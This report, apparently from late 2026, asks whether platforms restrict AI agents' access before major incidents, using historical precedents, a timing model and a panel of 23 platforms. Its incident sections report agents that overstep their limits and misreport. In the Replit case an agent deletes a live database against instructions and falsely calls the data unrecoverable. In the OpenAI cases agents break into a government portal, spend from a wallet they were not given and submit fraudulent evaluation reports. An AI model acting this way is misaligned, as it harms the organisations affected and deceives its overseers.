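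US state breach notification laws spread before anyone could tell whether they worked. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7% on average. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) used data up to 2019 and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. It found less identity theft in the early years, but no effect over the whole period.

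### The flash crash and automated trading

Some American brokers used to let hedge funds and other large customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with no check on the way. Traders called this "naked" access. It resembles an AI agent using its user's password, because the exchange saw the broker's name but the broker might not know what the customer's program was doing.

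The US financial regulator, the SEC, proposed to end the practice in January 2010. Its proposal, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), would have made brokers check every order automatically and reject any that exceeded a credit limit or looked like a mistake. The SEC calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second could place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, in two minutes.

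By then the SEC could cite several smaller accidents. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen but offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In 2008 mistaken orders briefly sent Google's share price down 93%. In 2009 the broker Southwest Securities lost $6.3 million in a quarter because a firm trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. The exchanges had responded mostly with advice, although Nasdaq had just won approval for a binding rule.

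The public could comment on the proposal until March 29. In the flash crash of May 6, share prices fell more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered. The SEC adopted its rule on November 3. The final version of *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) cites the crash as a striking example of how fast markets can move, but also states that the SEC was adopting the rule "substantially as proposed". Brokers had to comply with most of the rule by July 14, 2011, and with the rest by November 30, after an extension from the SEC.

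The flash crash therefore came before the rule but did not produce it. It was also a poor example of the problem, since government investigators traced the start of the crash to a fund's large automated sale of futures, which the rule does not cover. The crash may have led the SEC to act sooner or weakened opposition, though nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the rule's aim.

The crash did directly produce another rule. The New York Stock Exchange already slowed trading in a share that was falling fast, but other exchanges did not, so on May 6 many orders went to them. The SEC called the exchanges together and approved a common rule on June 10, five weeks after the crash. If the price of any share in the S&P 500 index moved by 10% within five minutes, every exchange would pause trading in that share for five minutes. An exchange that paused alone lost business to its rivals, much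 as a platform might if it alone restricted agents, and the SEC removed that disadvantage by binding all the exchanges.

The SEC's market access rule covered all brokers with market access by August 2012, but it didn't prevent the kind of accident the SEC had imagined. On August 1, the trading firm Knight Capital went live with new software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent out millions of unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the rule.

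### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its fuel melted. Birkland points out that the accident did no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. The industry presented it to Congress as a success for backup safety systems.

The utilities reacted among themselves as if they had narrowly escaped ruin. In October a commission appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set its own safety standards and check that plants met them. In December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and reports its findings to their managers. Every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

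The utilities had strong reasons to worry about each other's plants. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the regulator against all reactors. Federal law also required every operator to contribute if damage from one accident exceeded the plant's own insurance. A new industry insurer, which covered the cost of buying replacement electricity after an accident, required INPO membership. The utilities could share safety information freely because most were regional monopolies that didn't compete for customers.

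Membership did not guarantee good behaviour. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Nuclear regulation had also begun to tighten before the accident at Three Mile Island. Birkland cites research showing that the alliance of officials and politicians who promoted nuclear power had collapsed by 1974. But INPO seems to be a true case of convergence after an incident, since no such body existed before the accident and all the operators belonged to it soon afterwards.

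| Incident | Common rule | Share before | Share two years later | Did a draft exist before the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChoicePoint, February 2005 | State breach-notification law | 1 of 50 states (2%) | 35 of 50 states (70%) | Yes, California's law |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | Automatic checks on orders under the SEC's rule | No brokers | All brokers with market access | Yes, the SEC's proposal |
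| Flash crash, May 2010 | Common pause in trading a single share | No exchanges | All US stock exchanges | Only for pauses across the whole market |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | INPO membership | No nuclear utilities | All nuclear utilities | No |

The jumps from none to all are less impressive than they look, because a regulator's binding rule covers the whole group at once. The "no brokers" entry also leaves out brokers that already checked orders voluntarily. Nobody seems to have recorded how many did.

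None of these rules required a company to act alone and lose business to a rival. Legislatures and the SEC bound all the companies they covered, and the nuclear utilities hardly competed with each other. Banks, which have powerful regulators, could adopt common agent rules in a similar way. Online shops and most business-software vendors have no regulator that could quickly impose one agent policy on all of them, so the table probably overstates how uniformly they would react.

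### Rules that spread without a disaster

The closest precedent for AI agents that access bank accounts is the dispute over account aggregators, which show a customer's balances from several banks in one place. From the late 1990s, customers gave these services their bank passwords, and the services logged in as them and copied the balances.

Banks disliked this for years. In November 2015, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo disrupted some aggregators' access, citing security and the load on their servers. The next spring, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned shareholders that a dishonest employee at an aggregator could use a customer's password to steal money, and that the customer would bear the loss. The bank did not point to a major theft that had already happened.

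The two sides then negotiated. In 2017 JPMorgan agreed to give Intuit, which owned the budgeting app Mint, data through an API without the customer's password. Banks and financial-technology companies set up a body for common technical standards in 2018, and in 2020 JPMorgan announced that it would stop accepting shared passwords from such services. Large banks moved to an approved route over about five years, with no disaster to speed up the change. The change was incomplete, since agents now log in with customers' passwords.

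Email servers also changed gradually. On the early internet, a typical mail server was an "open relay", which forwarded messages from anyone to anyone. This helped when connections were unreliable, but from the mid-1990s spammers used other people's servers to send millions of messages. The Internet Mail Consortium, an industry group, found that 55% of mail servers were open relays in 1998 and fewer than 1% in 2002.

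No single attack caused this. Volunteers began to publish lists of servers that passed on spam, and other servers refused mail from any server listed. If an organisation left its relay open, its own staff's emails could therefore bounce. The makers of Sendmail, the most widely used mail server program, also turned relaying off by default in 1998. Administrators who installed the new version closed their relays without having to decide to, much like website owners who keep Cloudflare's default settings.

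Competition gives many platforms a reason to stay open to AI agents. The example of the mail servers shows how that incentive could reverse without a major incident. If payment networks or insurers began to charge platforms more for admitting unidentified agents, staying open would cost more than restricting access.

### Disasters without a common rule

In September 2017 the credit bureau Equifax disclosed a breach that exposed the financial information of 147 million people, about a thousand times as many as ChoicePoint first reported. Two years later Congress had not passed a general privacy law or a general breach-notification law. It did make credit freezes free in 2018. Freezes let people stop thieves from opening accounts in their name, but they do little to make companies protect data.

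Alabama and South Dakota, the last two states without breach-notification laws, passed them within a year of the Equifax disclosure. Such laws had already been the norm for more than a decade, so the change doesn't count as convergence under the rule used here.

Knight Capital's loss also led to no new common rule for brokers within two years. In November 2014, three months after that period ended, the SEC adopted stricter technology requirements for exchanges and clearing houses. The requirements did not cover trading firms like Knight.

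Balleisen and colleagues name mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant regulatory change. They also mention an important reform that did not follow a crisis, the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which limited sulphur pollution from American power stations.

### How the count changes

Selection can distort both the share of notorious incidents that lead to a common rule and the share of common rules that follow a notorious incident. Incidents that lead to no common rule lower the first share, and common rules adopted without such an incident lower the second.

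| Cases included | Result |
|---|---|
| **Incidents followed by a common rule within two years** | |
| ChoicePoint, the flash crash and Three Mile Island | 3 of 3 |
| The same, plus Equifax and Knight Capital | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| The same, plus mass shootings, Katrina and Sandy | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| **Common rules that followed a notorious incident** | |
| The four rules in the earlier table | 4 of 4 |
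| The same, plus bank data access, closed mail relays and the Acid Rain Program | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| The same, but with the SEC's market access rule counted as a precaution | 3 of 7 (43%) |

The lower figures are more believable than 100%, but they still depend on a few cases that were not chosen at random. Mass shootings are counted here as one incident although they are a series, and hurricanes have little in common with software failures. A wider search would probably find many more rules that companies adopted quietly, because people rarely write about precautions that work.

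The rate depends even more on what counts as an incident. If each of the 80 data breaches in the eight months to October 2005 counted separately, perhaps one in 80 set off a wave of laws. The four trading errors cited in the SEC's proposal, including a sudden fall in the chip designer Rambus's shares in January 2010, produced no common binding rule when they happened, but they later helped the SEC argue for one. Incidents that seem to change nothing can therefore contribute to a draft rule that is widely adopted after a larger incident.

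## What agent incidents have changed so far

Between July 2025 and October 2026, AI agents caused several publicly confirmed incidents. Someone usually tightened a rule within weeks, in most cases the company that ran the agent. Platforms that decide which outside agents to admit have made far fewer changes that they link to an incident.

The table lists the main incidents by the date they happened. Outside platforms can react to an incident only after they learn about it, so the date of disclosure matters more for judging whether an incident caused a restriction.

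| Incident | Happened | Became public | Did an agent cause the harm? | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion | July 2025 | July 2025 | Yes | First |
| Thefts through Drift | August 2025 | August 2025 | No, human thieves did | None |
| Medicare statistics portal | June 19, 2026 | September 2026 | Yes | Second |
| Payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | June 26, 2026 | By October 2026 | Yes | First, at most |
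| Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 2026 | Yes | First |

None of these incidents passes the third threshold, disruption or loss across many organisations at once.

### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from users' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was using it to build an app. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission. It also wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable. Lemkin restored the data himself, so the incident only narrowly passes the first threshold.

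Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes within days. Replit began separating the database an app uses during development from the one its users depend on. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a plan without changing the code. These limits applied to Replit's own agent, and no outside agent was involved, so Replit had no access policy to reconsider.

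No rival coding service appears to have announced a similar change because of Lemkin's loss. Replit itself soon gave its agent more freedom. In September 2025 it released Agent 3, which it advertised as able to work alone for up to 200 minutes. This is compatible with its earlier change, because leaving an agent unattended is less risky for customers if the agent can't reach live data.

### Tokens stolen from Drift

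Drift, a chat tool owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, answered visitors' questions on businesses' websites and passed promising sales leads to Salesforce. To send these leads, it held access tokens, which let it into each customer's Salesforce data without a password. Between August 8 and 18, 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations.

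Humans carried out the thefts, so they don't count as an agent incident here, though they would otherwise pass the third threshold. They are still a useful precedent because an invoice agent connected to an accounting system would hold the same kind of token, and a thief could use it in the same way.

The platforms reacted quickly. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens that gave Drift access to Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. On August 28, Salesforce cut off Salesloft's other products too. It reconnected them on September 7 but left Drift disconnected. Google found that the thieves had also read email in a few accounts connected to Drift, so it cancelled the tokens for that connection and disabled Drift's integration with Google Workspace.

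Neither company restricted AI chat tools in general. Some customers went further than the platforms. Cloudflare, one of the victims, disconnected every outside tool from its Salesforce system and issued new credentials before reconnecting them. Okta, which sells login software, had already limited its tokens to certain network addresses, and the thieves tried to take its data and failed.

Eight months later, Salesforce opened its main product to outside agents with Headless 360. The thefts left no lasting restriction on agents as a class, but Salesforce did keep a narrower one. From September 2025, most users could no longer connect an outside app unless their company's administrator had installed it. Salesforce seems to have introduced this rule mainly because of a separate series of thefts, in which callers tricked employees into approving a fake app. The rule would not have stopped the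 Drift thefts, because customers had approved Drift.

In November 2025 thieves did much the same thing through apps made by Gainsight, another supplier, and may have reached more than 200 customers' Salesforce data. Salesforce again cancelled one supplier's tokens. Both incidents were recent when it announced Headless 360. Salesforce evidently thought it could manage the risk by controlling who connects, or that its customers would not tolerate wider restrictions. Either way, thefts from hundreds of organisations did not push one of the largest business-software vendors towards keeping agents out.

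### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

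The Australian government did not hear of the breach for almost three months:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs.
- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.
- Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the flaw on September 15.
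- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

The breach was public by September 24. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been compromised, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had described the hack in a speech at the United Nations.

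The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the incident the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. It passes the second threshold because the government acknowledged a breach of its own system. The threshold does not require much damage, and there was little. Albanese later described the direct effects as minor, although he also called the incident "completely unacceptable".

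Services Australia was already fixing the flaw and strengthening the system by September 14, three days after its staff first read the email. Those repairs were not a policy on agents, and such a policy would have done little against a break-in.

The government's wider review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), came closer to a restriction on access. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* advises agencies to replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet where possible and move data into secure central stores. Following that advice would make some government data harder for both agents and people to reach. For example, a health economist who now downloads spending figures from a public portal might have to apply for them.

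### Australia's planned regulator

Most of Australia's response concerns the companies that build agents. On September 25, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported that laws starting in 2027 might require AI companies to report security breaches. Three days later OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), acknowledging unauthorised access to Australian government websites and a poor response afterwards. It also promised money for cyber defences and a local task force. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October and described new internal controls.

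On November 10 the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, and the reviewers suggested a new offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm.

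Albanese initially held back the full review, apparently for national security reasons, but PM&C has since published it. The reviewers found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. They wanted the government to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting incidents. They also wanted closer ties with AI companies, including staff exchanges and more research by those companies in Australia. The government is therefore not trying to keep the companies out.

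As of early December 2026, the regulator and its penalties were still only planned, and legislation was expected in 2027. Under the two-year test used for other industries, it is too early to say whether the breach will produce a common rule.

The link between the breach and the plan is unusually clear. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes the regulator as a response to the breach, and the government announced it about seven weeks after the breach became public. But the protections will form part of national AI standards that were already on the way. As with California's breach-notification law, an incident helped a rule that was already under way. No other government appears to have restricted agents' access to its own websites because of what happened in Australia.

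### OpenAI's published cases

Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16, 2026, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The models had obtained limited private data, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI then searched its records for other incidents.

OpenAI did not publish everything it knew. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had regarded this as another example of behaviour it had already described in its research. OpenAI also said that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a standard for reporting such behaviour.

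Later that month OpenAI published six cases, the first under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). By October 16 the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI often discovered or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

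Some of the 19 incidents did no harm outside OpenAI. In the most recent, on October 6, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. This was worrying for OpenAI's safety work, but it gave shops and banks little reason to change their access rules.

OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). That total covers notices sent by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It doesn't show that the third threshold has been passed, because the notices covered separate events and OpenAI has not confirmed a loss at each organisation. It is better evidence of how many incidents can stay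 hidden. Most of the organisations presumably didn't know that an agent had been in their systems, so they couldn't have changed their policies in response.

After these cases, OpenAI strengthened its security, blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work. These measures restrict agents, and OpenAI explicitly linked them to the incidents. But they apply only to models that OpenAI is training or testing, so they don't affect a customer who asks a finished agent to buy a pushchair.

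The affected platforms have announced much less. Neither Hugging Face nor its competitors appear to have closed their services to agents. Most of the 100 organisations are not publicly known, so some may have restricted agents without announcing it.

Nineteen cases from OpenAI also don't show that its agents misbehave more than other companies' agents. OpenAI searched its old records and published some of what it found, while a company that doesn't look for incidents will have none to report. The Australian reviewers mention comparable incidents that Anthropic revealed.

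### The US banks in October 2026

The banks restricted agents without pointing to a confirmed loss. According to EconoTimes, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, explained the bank's policy during its October 13 earnings call. He said the bank would not let in "just any outside agent" because of the risk to clients and to JPMorgan itself, and that it was developing tools to handle agents. The quotation appears in a Reuters report published by Dunya News as *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

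The same week, Richard Wurster, chief executive of the brokerage Charles Schwab, said that it was blocking unauthorised agents. He receives a daily count of the blocks and said "it's not many", which he thinks is because few people use agents for their finances. He wanted control over how customers prove their identity and over "the experience". The first is a security reason, but the second could equally be commercial, since a brokerage doesn't want its customers to deal only with someone else's assistant.

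On October 22 Mills published the Axios report on unvetted agents inside bank accounts. Her sources described agents that seemed to exceed their instructions and some that had contacted banks' call centres. One official said the industry had grave concerns, and executives described the situation as horrifying. Banks were rapidly rewriting their terms of service, and Bank of America and Citi had joined JPMorgan in restricting agents.

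Two of Reuters' own sources later confirmed that major banks were blocking agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. Banks typically flag and stop a transaction when they notice that a customer has shared a login with an agent. Morgan Stanley had also blocked outside agents, though it reported no rogue ones.

Schwab and Morgan Stanley therefore acted with little or no sign of trouble on their own systems, which looks like precaution. A brokerage whose customers hardly use agents also loses very few customers by blocking them. Turning agents away will be harder once a fifth of customers depend on them. Executives seem aware of this, because several told Mills that customers would want agents and that the industry would have to find a middle ground.

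Mills reports that the banks have also made "day after" plans for a serious incident, to quickly secure accounts and restore customers' access. A bank that already expects an incident may change its policy less when one happens.

### Who bears the loss

When a customer has shared a login with an agent and a payment is wrong, either the bank or the customer bears the loss.

The main rules for US consumers are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. If a thief uses a stolen card or login, a customer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. A customer who takes longer can lose up to $500, or more if they don't report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows them. The bank usually covers the rest of the loss.

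The customer's liability changes when they give someone the login. Transfers by that person count as authorised until the customer tells the bank that they no longer are. According to the official commentary on the regulation, the customer is fully liable even if, for example, a family member or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed. If a court treated an agent the same way, a customer whose agent paid the wrong person $2,000 would lose the money. Reuters' banking source likewise said that a transaction can't be deemed unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials.

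| What happens to $2,000 in a consumer's account | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong person by mistake | The customer |
| The customer tells the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, but it accepts another | The bank |
| A thief steals the login from the agent's maker and uses it | The bank, apart from the customer's limited share |
| A thief hides instructions in a document, and the agent pays the thief | Unsettled |

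The last case is unsettled because the customer authorised the agent but not the thief. A court could compare the agent to a co-worker who made a foolish payment or to a stolen card. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's Assistant a tool under the hacking statute, but that doesn't decide who pays under a banking law.

These rules seem to weaken the case that liability makes banks restrict agents early. If customers pay for an agent's ordinary mistakes, the bank can let them take the risk. But the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and many banks can't tell whether an agent is following its user's instructions. When the records are unclear, the bank may have to refund the customer even if the agent did what it was told.

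The larger danger is that thieves steal many logins at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 of a bank's customers share their logins with the same agent company. In an ordinary year, 100 of them each dispute a $2,000 payment, and the bank loses $200,000 if it refunds them all. If thieves steal all the logins and take $2,000 from each account, the loss is $200 million. The bank would probably bear nearly all of it, because the customers gave their logins to the agent company, not to the thieves. A bank can't sensibly wait for a loss like that before deciding whether to accept shared logins.

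Regulation E doesn't explain every financial firm's policy. It protects only consumers, so the small manufacturer with the invoice agent would have to rely on commercial law and its contract with the bank. It also exempts most transfers made to buy or sell securities, and trading is a large part of what Schwab's customers do. A brokerage may still refund a customer to protect its reputation, or may fear a lawsuit over a disastrous trade.

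### Before an incident, after one, or because of one

Slack's May 2025 limits predate every incident in the table. eBay and SAP acted after the Replit deletion but before the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse after the Hugging Face breach and within days of the news from Australia. The banks explained their blocks after both events. No incident has yet passed the third threshold, so all of these restrictions came before any incident of that kind.

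Companies may have acted before their executives spoke about it. Wurster was already receiving daily reports when he described Schwab's blocks, so Schwab must have started earlier. Banks' objections to shared passwords are older still, and JPMorgan was already fighting account aggregators over them in 2015. Mills notes that most banks' guidelines require people to log in to their own accounts, so in October 2026 the banks were partly applying an old rule to AI agents.

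Four responses are much easier to connect to a particular incident, because the organisations did so themselves.

| Response | How soon | Who or what it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Replit separates live databases from development | Announced within days | Replit's own agent |
| Salesforce and Google disconnect Drift | Within about ten days of the last thefts | One outside supplier |
| OpenAI limits its models' internet access during training and tests | Announced within six weeks of its disclosure about Hugging Face | OpenAI's own models |
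| Australia plans an AI safety regulator | About seven weeks after the breach became public | AI developers, if parliament passes the law |

None of these is a general rule about what customers' agents may do on a platform. Salesforce and Google came closest, but they blocked only one supplier, whose tokens thieves had stolen. The broader restrictions by eBay, SAP, Amazon and the banks have other reasons, such as load, control over customers and fear of future theft. So far, platforms have written their broadest rules without a confirmed incident and have responded to incidents with narrower fixes.

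Mills's report complicates this a little, because her sources said that several banks had restricted agents over concerns about what agents were doing in customers' accounts. If some agents did exceed their instructions, those banks were reacting to minor incidents that the public can't verify.

Several banks also described restrictions in the same month. The summer's breaches may have prompted them, but Muse's launch in September is another good explanation, because many companies then faced the same new agent at about the same time. A bank worried about Muse users sharing their passwords would have had reason to act in October even if nobody had broken into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal.

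Timing alone can't show which of these explanations is right, because major disclosures about misbehaving agents became so frequent. Between July 21 and October 16, 2026, the longest gap between them was about five weeks, so almost any restriction from that period came soon after one, whatever the reason for the restriction.

Restrictions imposed a day apart can have unrelated causes. Amazon put up its barrier against Perplexity's Comet on August 19, 2025, and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on August 20. Amazon was defending its shop against an agent that customers had chosen to use, while Salesforce was stopping thieves. When Amazon acted, the public didn't yet know about the Drift thefts, and Amazon had been arguing with Perplexity for months.

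## A timing model and a forecast

Whether restrictions become the norm before the first major incident depends mainly on how the rate at which open platforms restrict agents compares with the rate of major incidents. A small model converts these rates into probabilities, using rough values from the record of 23 platforms.

### A race between two rates

Suppose many platforms start out open, and each open platform restricts agents at a yearly rate *a*. This is a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If *a* = 0.3, about 26% of open platforms restrict agents within a year. The figure is below 30% because fewer platforms are still open later in the year. A major incident arrives at a yearly rate *m*. If *m* = 0.5, the average wait for one is two years. These letters are unrelated to those in the two-platform game.

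For any one platform, either it restricts agents first or the incident happens first. The chance that it restricts first is its own rate divided by the two rates together:

*a*/(*a* + *m*) = 0.3/0.8 = 38%

Every platform has the same chance, so 38% is also the expected share of platforms that restrict agents when the incident arrives.

At *a* = 0.3, half the platforms have restricted agents after 2.3 years, so a majority restricts them before the first major incident only if none happens in that time. The chance of this is 2 to the power of −*m*/*a*, or 31%.

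### Platforms that reopen

Some platforms will later lift their restrictions. If restricted platforms reopen at a yearly rate *r*, the expected share restricted at the time of the incident becomes *a*/(*a* + *r* + *m*). With *r* = 0.2, that is 0.3/1.0, or 30%.

The chance of a prior majority falls further, to about 17%. Reopening slows the climb, so half the platforms restrict agents only after 3.6 years. The formula is

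((*a* − *r*)/2*a*) to the power of *m*/(*a* + *r*)

and here the exponent is exactly 1, which leaves 0.1/0.6.

Reopening also sets a ceiling. As more platforms restrict agents, more of them are in a position to reopen, until the two flows cancel out. This happens when the restricted share is *a*/(*a* + *r*), which is 60% in the example. If *r* equals *a*, the ceiling is 50%, and the share approaches it without ever passing it. If *r* is larger, the ceiling is lower. Restriction then never reaches a majority before an incident, even if the incident takes a century to arrive. (With only 20 or 30 platforms, luck could briefly push the count over half.)

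### Imitation and alarm

So far the model has assumed that each platform decides independently. Platforms that fear being the last one open would instead be more likely to restrict agents once others had. Suppose an open platform's rate of adopting restrictions rises with the share of platforms that already have them, from 0.3 per year when none do to 0.6 when half do. If no platform reopens, a majority then restricts agents after 1.5 years instead of 2.3, and the chance that this happens before the first major incident rises from 31% to 46%.

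Platforms can copy openness too, as ServiceNow partly did with Salesforce.

An incident may itself raise *a*, which would affect only how restrictions spread afterward. After ChoicePoint's disclosure, state breach-notification laws spread at a yearly rate of about 0.6. In the example with reopening, 30% of platforms restrict agents when the incident happens. If *a* stays at 0.3, the share is 42% a year later. If *a* rises to 0.6, the share is 55%, a majority that would not have existed by then without the incident.

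The model treats *a* and *m* as unrelated, which is probably wrong. An open platform gives agents more chances to misuse a customer's access, so widespread openness should bring an incident sooner, and early restriction would delay one. Neither effect applies much to break-ins.

### The definition of "major" matters most

Without reopening or imitation, the result depends only on the ratio of *m* to *a*, so either doubling *m* or halving *a* cuts the 31% to 10%. Reasonable people might disagree about *a* by a factor of two or three, but *m* can vary tenfold depending on what counts as a major incident.

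| What counts as major | Illustrative *m* | Chance of a prior majority if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed breach or loss at one organisation | 4 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| An acknowledged breach of a critical or government system | 1 | 10% |
| Disruption or loss across many organisations at once | 0.4 | 40% |

Two people who agree completely about how platforms behave can therefore give opposite answers. The next most important factor is the rate of reopening, because if *r* is close to *a*, a majority before the incident is nearly impossible under any definition.

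### A panel of 23 platforms

The panel covers business software, banking, retail, a listings site, and an airline. Each date is when the platform published or visibly applied its first restriction on agents, or when the press reported it. Dashes mark platforms with no known restriction on the five-step scale.

| Platform | Restricted from | Step in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Business software** | | |
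| Slack | May 2025 | Approved route only |
| SAP | April 2026 | Approved route only |
| ServiceNow | May 2026 | Metered |
| Workday | June 2026 | Approved route only |
| Figma | By October 2026 | Approved route only |
| Salesforce | – | Open |
| Microsoft | – | Open |
| Zoho | – | Open |
| Datadog | – | Open, with a cap on requests |
| HubSpot | – | Open, with a charge planned |
| Oracle | – | Unclear |
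| **Banking** | | |
| JPMorgan Chase | October 2026 | Read-only or stricter |
| Bank of America | October 2026 | Probably read-only or stricter |
| Citi | October 2026 | Probably read-only or stricter |
| Morgan Stanley | October 2026 | Banned |
| Charles Schwab | By October 2026 | Banned without authorisation |
| **Retail, listings and travel** | | |
| Amazon | August 2025 | Banned |
| eBay | February 2026 | Banned without permission |
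| Yelp | By October 2026 | Metered |
| Walmart | October 2026 | Approved route only |
| Shopify | – | Open by default |
| Home Depot | – | Open to agents that identify themselves |
| Delta | – | Unclear |

Microsoft and Zoho are in the panel because of a comparison by CustomerThink. Microsoft advertises support for agents built with rivals' tools and controls them through identity checks, monitoring and rate limits. Zoho's MCP server works with any AI model. The design software company Figma vets users of its MCP server, according to the Taiwanese news report *科技巨頭紛祭API存取限制 AI代理戰爭掀新篇章* (商傳媒, 2026).

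Oracle is hard to classify because two of its steps leave open whether a manufacturer's own invoice agent may work directly in its finance software. In July 2026, Oracle began letting developers use outside coding agents such as Claude Code to build applications inside its governance framework. Gayton (2026), in *Oracle shifts agent controls toward data-layer security*, reports that the company is also moving controls on agents' access into the database itself, where they could apply whichever route an agent took.

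InternetUA reports that JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, objected in October to agents that move money by using shared logins and reading the screen, and said the bank tries to block them.

eBay's date could be February or November. Its user agreement banned shopping agents in February, but Muse could still browse the site for months afterwards. Apetrei (2026), in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse*, describes a user whose daily digest of watches for sale stopped working after several weeks. As of November 12, Muse's access was inconsistent. eBay's spokesperson would not comment on whether the company had recently added new limits.

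By the end of October, 14 of the 23 platforms (61%) had metered agent access or restricted it further. Twelve (52%) required an approved route or something stricter, and seven (30%) let agents do no more than read. These counts exclude Datadog's cap and Home Depot's identity rule, which are restrictions under the broad definition but don't fit a step on the scale.

Whether restrictions in the panel came before or after the first major incident depends on which incident counts as major. When Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025, Slack was the only platform that restricted agents. Six platforms had restrictions when the Hugging Face breach became public a year later, and six or seven had them when Australia's Medicare breach became public in September 2026. The count then rose to 14 within about five weeks. Restrictions therefore reached a majority of the panel after the first acknowledged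 breach of a government system, but before any incident that hit many organisations at once.

That majority depends on the five banks among the 14. Without them, the panel splits evenly, with nine platforms restricting agents and nine not. The majority's timing is also uncertain. Bank executives described their blocks in October, but the blocks may have begun earlier. If all five banks had acted before July, 11 platforms would have had restrictions when the Hugging Face breach became public, and Figma or Yelp could have brought the total to a majority.

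The panel is also biased toward companies that turn agents away, because journalists write about them. A larger panel should include Atlassian, GitHub and Google Workspace. If all three proved to be open, the share of business-software platforms that at least meter agents would fall from 45% to 36%, and approved routes would no longer have an overall majority.

### From dates to rates

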